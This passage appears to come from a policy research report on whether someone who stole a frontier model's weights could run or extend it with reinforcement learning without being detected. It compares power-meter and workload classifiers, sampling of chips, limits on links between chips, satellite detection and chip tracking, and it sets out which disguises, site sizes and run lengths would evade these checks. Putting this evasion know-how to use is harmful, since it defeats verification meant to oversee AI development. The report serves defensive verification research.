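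| Kimpson | Current, compared with declared work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of the whole site | Simulation | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

Kimpson and colleagues appear to have the best result for detecting disguised training, but they didn't test the disguise that was hardest to detect in the other two chip-level studies. Their model also had only 168 million parameters. In all four studies, at least some disguises had drawbacks for whoever was training the model. In a small experiment, the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried against their power meter nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

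None of the four studies tested RL, so their accuracy figures don't apply to an RL run as a whole. We found no other published study that tested RL.

The part of training that updates the weights should be recognisable, because it includes a backward pass and a change to the weights, and generation has neither. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the change to the weights was the most distinctive part of training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training necessarily uses about three times as much energy per token as running a model, but this doesn't help with chips that only generate.

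It is harder to predict whether the classifiers would label RL generation as serving. Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of serving included only prompt reading, not the generation of new tokens. Their classifiers also made errors on unfamiliar workloads. When Kimpson tried the two published versions on his own recordings, one labelled all the prompt reading as training. The other labelled only 2.4% of it as training but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

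If the operator had declared a text service, Kimpson's check might accept RL generation, or it might flag it because RL generates in large batches that shrink as answers finish. In one of his experiments, the verifier had only four minutes of recordings from a single day, and the check flagged 29% of ordinary generation on other days. More varied recordings solved that problem but could make the check more likely to accept RL generation.

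A verifier would also have to look at the right chips at the right time. On shared chips, R1-Zero's updates took so little of each cycle that a random 30-second sample would usually have caught only generation. If separate chips do the updating, they may be a small minority. If 16 of a site's 1,000 chips do the updating and an inspector tests 50 at random, the chance of testing at least one of the 16 is about 56%.

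Testing every chip all the time would produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. On a site with 10,000 chips serving users, that would be about 300 chips at any moment. They note that a verifier can raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

Accounting for a site's computation may be a better way to identify RL generation than trying to classify the workload. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computation of any type a site could have hidden. According to Kimpson, the limit on hidden computation becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work. An inspector could also ask who received the generated text. A site that produces billions of tokens a day for no identifiable users would need to explain why, even if every chip appeared to be serving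 users.

### Machines for the tasks

Reinforcement learning on programming tasks can need hundreds of CPU servers to run its sandboxes. Pre-training needs CPUs mainly to prepare and deliver text, and a simple chat service needs few CPUs.

But coding services such as Cursor give their customers' agents similar sandboxes, and RL on mathematics problems needs hardly any extra machines. Large numbers of sandboxes are therefore a reason to question a site's claim that it offers only chat, but their absence is only weak evidence that no training is taking place.

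A cloud provider would see someone rent the machines, but a thief could rent the machines from one company and the chips from another. An outside observer could not distinguish the machines' power draw from the rest of the site's, but an inspector with a meter on each server could.

### Limiting the links between chips

Some proposals would make training physically difficult instead of trying to recognise it. One way is to let chips communicate at full speed within a small group but only slowly with chips in other groups. A group of 16 H100s could still run the reference model for users, but pre-training a model of that size would need fast links among hundreds or thousands of chips.

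RL weakens this safeguard because each group can generate its attempts independently, as Cursor's dispersed clusters did, and needs only a modest connection to receive new weights.

A very low bandwidth limit would also interfere with generation. At 3 megabits per second, a group could still send and receive plain text easily, but a 20 GiB update would take 16 hours and loading a new one-terabyte model would take a month. Services that handle images or long documents would suffer. Governments might accept such a limit under an agreement to freeze AI development, but without one, commercial operators would have little reason to. Chips already in use have no such limit built in.

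Supporters of link limits can reply that someone still has to update the weights. Ordinary full training of the reference model takes hundreds of chips that must constantly exchange data.

For a rough estimate of the traffic between chips, suppose the model represents each token as a list of 7,000 numbers, at two bytes each, and sends it to eight parts in each of 60 layers. If every part is on a different chip, sending the lists out and the results back takes about 13 MB per token. The backward pass doubles this. At the 924 tokens per second per chip in NVIDIA's benchmark, each chip would have to send about 200 gigabits per second. Real systems need less because they keep some of the parts together, but they still need far more than a dispersed generating site does.

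This reply works well for full training, which doesn't fit on a group of 16 H100s. A team would have to split the model across slow links or keep reloading weights from slower memory, and either would slow the updates considerably.

The reply is much weaker for adapters, because a single group can train them. If other groups generated the attempts, 16 H100s would need roughly one to six weeks to train an adapter on as many tokens as R1-Zero generated. So whether link limits would protect a stolen model of this size depends largely on how well adapters work in large RL runs, which is still an open question.

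## Running against extending: one stolen model in five scenarios

Even if a meter can't reliably distinguish training from ordinary use, the amount of hardware might still reveal a thief. Developers now use so much reinforcement learning (RL) that improving a stolen model may take a very large training run. That should require more chips than running the model does, and someone is more likely to notice more chips. If so, the growing share of RL makes extending a stolen model easier to detect than running it. This section tests that argument with five scenarios for the reference model, which has 1.04 trillion weights and 32 billion active parameters.

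### The scenarios and their assumptions

- A 16-chip machine runs the model for a year at 10% of peak speed.
- A fleet serves 100,000 streams for a year. A stream is one reply in progress, and each grows by 21 tokens a second. For every token they write, the chips also process 1.6 tokens of input.
- A team trains an adapter on 100 million tokens at 11% of peak, the speed that Workshop Labs reached.
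- A team repeats R1-Zero's RL run on the reference model, with the same number and length of answers.
- A team adds 10²⁵ FLOP, the more plausible estimate for Composer 2, at 10% of peak overall.

All the chips are H100s with a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a year has 8,766 hours. The table assumes 1 kW per chip, including cooling, because *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a site of 10,000 H100s with 10 MW. The training figures cover one successful run and exclude experiments.

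| Scenario | FLOP | H100-hours | H100s | Months | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-chip machine running the model | 5 × 10²² | 140,000 | 16 | 12 | 16 kW |
| Fleet serving 100,000 streams | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 17 million | 2,000 | 12 | 2 MW |
| Adapter | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 33 | 8 | 0.006 (4 hours) | 8 kW |
| R1-sized RL run | 1 × 10²² | 88,000 | 256 | 0.5 | 256 kW |
| Composer-sized extension over a year | 10²⁵ | 28 million | 3,200 | 12 | 3.2 MW |
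| The same extension in seven weeks | 10²⁵ | 28 million | 24,000 | 1.6 | 24 MW |

The Composer-sized extension has two rows, one for seven weeks and one for a year, because the number of chips depends on the deadline. Cursor probably had K2.5's weights for roughly seven weeks before it released Composer 2. The total compute is also uncertain. At 0.9 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 10 to 25% utilisation, the year-long version would need 1,200 to 5,800 chips. At 1% utilisation, the worst case in Denain and Wu's appendix, 10²⁵ FLOP in a year would need 32,000 chips.

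Running a model can take more computation than training it further. In a year, the 16-chip machine performs about five times as many FLOP as the R1-sized run requires and nearly 4,000 times as many as the adapter job requires. The fleet, also in a year, performs about as many as the Composer-sized extension requires.

### How fast the chips serve the model

The fleet's size comes from a real service. Atlas Cloud's *Cross node expert parallelism* reprints DeepSeek's account of 24 hours in February 2025, when its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of 227 servers with eight H800s each. The servers generated 168 billion tokens at 20 to 22 tokens a second per stream, which works out to about 93,000 streams at once on 1,814 chips. They also processed 266 billion input tokens that weren't already in storage.

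Benchmarks on H200s suggest fewer chips might be enough. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 3,000 tokens a second per chip for a model of the reference size, and vLLM, a free software project for serving models, reports 2,200 for a DeepSeek model. At those speeds, 700 to 950 chips could generate all 100,000 replies.

But LMSYS's figure covers only the 12 servers that generated replies, and four others processed the prompts. The test used 2,000 prompt tokens for every 100 reply tokens. At that ratio, the four servers could process prompts fast enough to support only 11,000 reply tokens a second, while the other 12 could generate 288,000. A real service with long new prompts would need many more chips than LMSYS's figure implies.

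Faster replies also take more chips. At 50 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens a second per chip, so 100,000 streams would need about 5,100 H200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives only 74 tokens a second per chip, so the same streams would need about 67,000 H100s. The H100 probably does worse because it has less memory and can't handle as many conversations at once.

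This also reduces what the small machine could do. At 74 tokens a second per chip, its 16 H100s would generate about 100 million tokens a day, a tenth of the lowest estimate in the first section for servers using 5% of their peak. They could handle at most 24 fast conversations at once, rather than 230.

The effect on the FLOP total depends on whether SemiAnalysis's 74 counts input tokens as well as output. Its test has about eight input tokens for each output token. If the 74 covers output only, the chips used around 5% of their peak, and the year's total would be 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. If it includes input, they used about 0.6%, and the total would be 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than the R1-sized run.

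Even sixteen chips are more than the model needs. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Discoverer supercomputing centre, describes how to run it on a single server with eight H200s.

### Whether a useful extension needs a large run

The Composer-sized extension is the best support for this premise. Making K2.5 competitive at programming probably took around a thousand times as many FLOP as R1-Zero's run, and a broad improvement to a leading model would take more. For example, the tenfold increase in RL worked out earlier would need about five times the compute of the Composer-sized extension.

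The adapter job contradicts the premise, because further training can be useful without coming close to beating the original developer. A hundred million tokens are enough to remove a model's safeguards or fit it to one kind of work. RL through an adapter may do more. LMSYS (2026) trained an adapter this way for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. The same chips generated the attempts and updated the adapter. Even if LMSYS used 256 chips, the run would have taken about 3,100 chip-hours, 3% of what R1-Zero's took.

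This is the first sign in these cases that adapter RL works on a model of more than a trillion parameters, as Thinking Machines' experiments on small models suggested it might. But it is weak evidence that a thief could gain a new ability with so little compute. R1-Zero, a much older and smaller model, reached 77.9% on the same test, so K3 could presumably solve most of these problems before this training. The low starting score may come from a limit on answer length, in which case the training mostly taught K3 to work within the limit. LMSYS ran the experiment to demonstrate its software, not to find out how much K3 could improve.

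A subject the developer neglected is a more convincing exception. The earlier estimate for a million attempts in such a subject was 4,500 to 18,000 H100-hours, at most a fifth of the R1-sized run. Heavier post-training by the developer makes such gaps rarer, but it doesn't increase the compute needed to fill those that remain.

### Whether a large run needs more chips than running the model

A thief who would otherwise run the model on 16 chips would need 200 times as many for the year-long Composer-sized extension, and 1,500 times as many for the seven-week version. Even the R1-sized run takes 16 times as many if the team trains all the weights in the ordinary way.

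Running a large fleet can take as many chips as extending the model. Serving 100,000 streams takes about 2,000 chips for as long as the service lasts, while a Composer-sized extension takes 1,200 to 5,800 chips for a year. If replies must be fast, the service could easily need more chips than the training. A thief who wants a commercial product, or wants a whole government to use the model, needs a large fleet even without any training.

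At the small end, the 16-chip machine could do the R1-sized run in about seven and a half months by training an adapter. The thief could switch from running the model to extending it without adding chips.

The comparison between running and extending a stolen model depends less on the two activities than on how many people use it and how soon the thief needs the improved version. Growth in RL raises the compute needed for a broad improvement, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of users a thief might want to serve.

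### Whether more chips are more likely to attract notice

The seven-week extension supports this premise if it runs at a single site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites with around 10,000 H100s are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, and that detection gets much harder below that size because the cooling equipment is less conspicuous. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

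In a test by Joshua Clymer, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. By this measure, the 24,000-chip cluster would be large enough to detect.

More chips raise the risk of discovery only when they make a site large enough for the available methods to detect. If the same extension were spread over a year, it would need a 3.2 MW site, as large as one that Clymer's classifier missed. That site would have 12 times as many chips as the cluster for the R1-sized run, but an outsider would have trouble finding either.

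That range is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10,000-chip figure is based on one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also can't rule out that an owner who actively conceals a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues consider only sites above 100,000 chips hard to hide.

A data centre may also be known without attracting suspicion, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onwards. It cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, many of which could house AI chips without new construction. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW.

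Chip tracking has a poor record so far. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations that smugglers had moved nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. It estimates the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. The year-long extension would need about 1% of the documented amount, and the seven-week extension would need 8%. Investigators noticed many of these chips, but often only after the chips had gone missing, and knowing a chip is missing doesn't reveal what it is running.

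The argument from scale therefore holds mainly for a thief who wants a broad improvement within weeks, trains at one large site, and would otherwise have run the model on a small machine.

### The RL that comes with the weights

As developers train models with more RL, a thief who takes the weights also gets the benefit of all that training, which the argument leaves out.

Suppose the developer of a model the size of the reference model used 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and, as was typical before late 2024, 1% as much for later training. At 25% utilisation for pre-training and 10% for the rest, producing the weights would take about 7 million H100-hours. If the developer instead used as many FLOP for RL as for pre-training, the total would be about 23 million. RL would account for 17 million of those hours because of its lower utilisation, and renting that much chip time would cost $25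 million to $50 million. The 16-chip machine could run the trained model immediately but would need more than a century to repeat the RL.

The developer paid for experiments as well as the final runs. The weights benefit from the experiments that worked, but the thief doesn't learn which ones those were and couldn't easily use them to build a successor.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how laboratories with little compute can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users. Theft makes up for the first two disadvantages for one generation of models, but not the third, because a thief still needs the chips to serve each user.

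An RL run the size of R1's would be very useful to someone who had stolen only a base model, but a finished frontier model has already been trained to reason. RL's growing share of training therefore makes the least visible scenario, a 16 kW machine that only runs the model, more attractive relative to all the others.

Two things reduce this advantage. First, RL teaches models to write much longer answers, so running them takes more chip time per task. At 100,000 tokens per programming session, the 16-chip machine could handle about 21,000 sessions a day at 10% of peak, but only about 1,000 at the speed SemiAnalysis measured on H100s. Even 1,000 is plenty for a small group. Second, some of the model's skill depends on the developer's own tools. Kimi K2.5 scored lower in Cursor's software than in Moonshot's own tests, so a stolen model might score a few points lower without the original tools.

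A thief can also use the stolen model to extend a different one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, presumably to train its own models on them. Anthropic could see those exchanges because they went through its service. With stolen weights, the thief would generate such exchanges privately.

At 2,000 tokens each, 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, which the 16-chip machine could generate in 12 days at 10% of peak. Full training of a reference-sized model on that text would take about 5,600 H100-hours at 25% utilisation. The thief's model would then gain some of the abilities that the victim developed through RL, without the thief doing a large RL run.

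### A thief who already owns a large fleet

Everything so far applies to a thief who has to acquire chips for the job. A company or government with a large declared fleet already has them, so its number of chips is almost useless as a sign.

DeepSeek's service shows how much capacity might be left for training. It used 278 servers at its busiest and an average of 227 over the day. The difference of 51 servers comes to about 9,800 chip-hours a day. DeepSeek says it moves servers from its users to research and training at night. If a thief with the same fleet could use those hours as efficiently as R1-Zero's run used its chips, the R1-sized run would take nine days and need no new hardware.

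The Composer-sized extension would take nearly eight years in the same spare hours, so a fleet of that size couldn't hide it in the daily variation in its service's use. A fleet ten times as large could finish in about nine months. For the largest owners, the extension would take up a tiny share of their compute. According to Cursor, its next model will use Colossus 2, a data centre with a million H100-equivalents. The year-long extension would occupy 0.3% of them.

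RL can tolerate this kind of intermittent access to chips better than pre-training can. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes many partial or complete outages of the services that generated sessions or ran the coding environments, and none of these outages stopped the training job. A fleet owner could likewise use chips for generation whenever customers didn't need them. The cluster that updates the weights has to be available more steadily, but it contains only some of the chips used in the run.

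Serving customers can provide part of the computation that training needs. Cursor also trains Composer on live use. It releases an updated version to its customers, treats their reactions as the reward, and can repeat this several times a day. Normal service already generates the attempts, so only the updates take extra compute.

Training on 1% of the replies from the fleet with 100,000 streams would add about 390 H100-hours a day at 25% utilisation, which a group of 256 chips could complete in an hour and a half. This wouldn't match a Composer-sized run, but it could keep improving the model where its users find it weakest.

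The disadvantage of a declared fleet for a thief is that, under an agreement with inspections, verifiers would know where the chips are and could check their workloads, though imperfectly. The owner of a secret cluster avoids the inspectors but has to keep the site hidden. Without such an agreement, the owner of a declared fleet doesn't need to hide the hardware, only where the weights came from.

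### Spreading a run over years

A thief with few chips could also train for longer. The Composer-sized extension would take five years with 640 chips, at a site drawing only 0.64 MW, and 200 years with 16 chips.

Training methods improve in the meantime, which makes very slow runs a poor choice. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. If a run would take L years when started today, and the thief waits t years before starting it with better methods, the total time is:

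time to finish = t + L ÷ 3ᵗ

The total time is shortest if the thief waits until the run itself would take about 11 months. A thief with 640 chips, who would need five years if training started now, should therefore wait about a year and a half and would finish two and a half years from now. By the same formula, a thief with 16 chips would finish in just under six years.

These dates are optimistic for the thief, because they hold only if other people publish the better methods and those methods work as well on an old model as on new ones. The threefold figure is for AI training in general, and RL on one fixed model may improve more slowly. Other developers would be using the same methods on newer models, so a thief who finished after six years would probably have a worse model than one available to download for free.

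A longer run therefore helps a thief only up to a point. Stretching a run from seven weeks to a year cuts the number of chips by a factor of seven, and the Composer-sized extension is then no longer easy to spot by satellite. Stretching it much further mainly delays the result. A thief who wants an improvement on that scale while it still matters would find it hard to manage with fewer than about a thousand chips.

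### Specialists, tasks and data

A large extension needs people as well as chips. They have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and any of them might reveal the project. *How to Catch a GPU* lists whistleblowers, interviews and monitoring researchers' employment among the ways to find hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that methods based on people could still work against very scattered networks, because those would involve many accomplices.

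The number of accomplices depends on the job. MIRI expects secret pre-training spread over small sites to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. The year-long Composer-sized extension would fill only 200 groups of 16 chips, and many of those groups could share a building. A few people could train the adapter. Specialists are therefore a better sign of a Composer-sized extension than of anything smaller, though a company that already trains models employs them for legitimate reasons.

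Purchases of task environments are of limited use for detecting a thief. A thief who ordered thousands of programming tasks from a specialist company would leave invoices and contracts, but so does every other AI company that buys them. Cursor builds its own environments with a tool called Composer autoinstall, which uses an earlier version of the model to set up software projects and check that they run, so that the next version can train on them. A thief could do the same with the stolen model, running it for a few more hours instead of making a purchase that a seller would remember.

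Purchases of training data have the same weakness. DeepSeek's own models wrote most of R1's worked examples. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor hasn't disclosed the extra data behind Composer 2.5. A thief would be most likely to buy large amounts of data in a specialised subject where little public material exists and the stolen model is weak. An unusual order for laboratory records, for example, might reveal more about the thief's aim than a count of chips would.

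Running the model for many users risks exposing the theft. Customers of a service with 100,000 streams talk to the model all day, and they can include the victim's staff. Users identified Composer 2's base within days from a leftover name. A thief who extended the model in private and kept it for a small group would avoid that kind of exposure, even if the training used more chips than the service would have.
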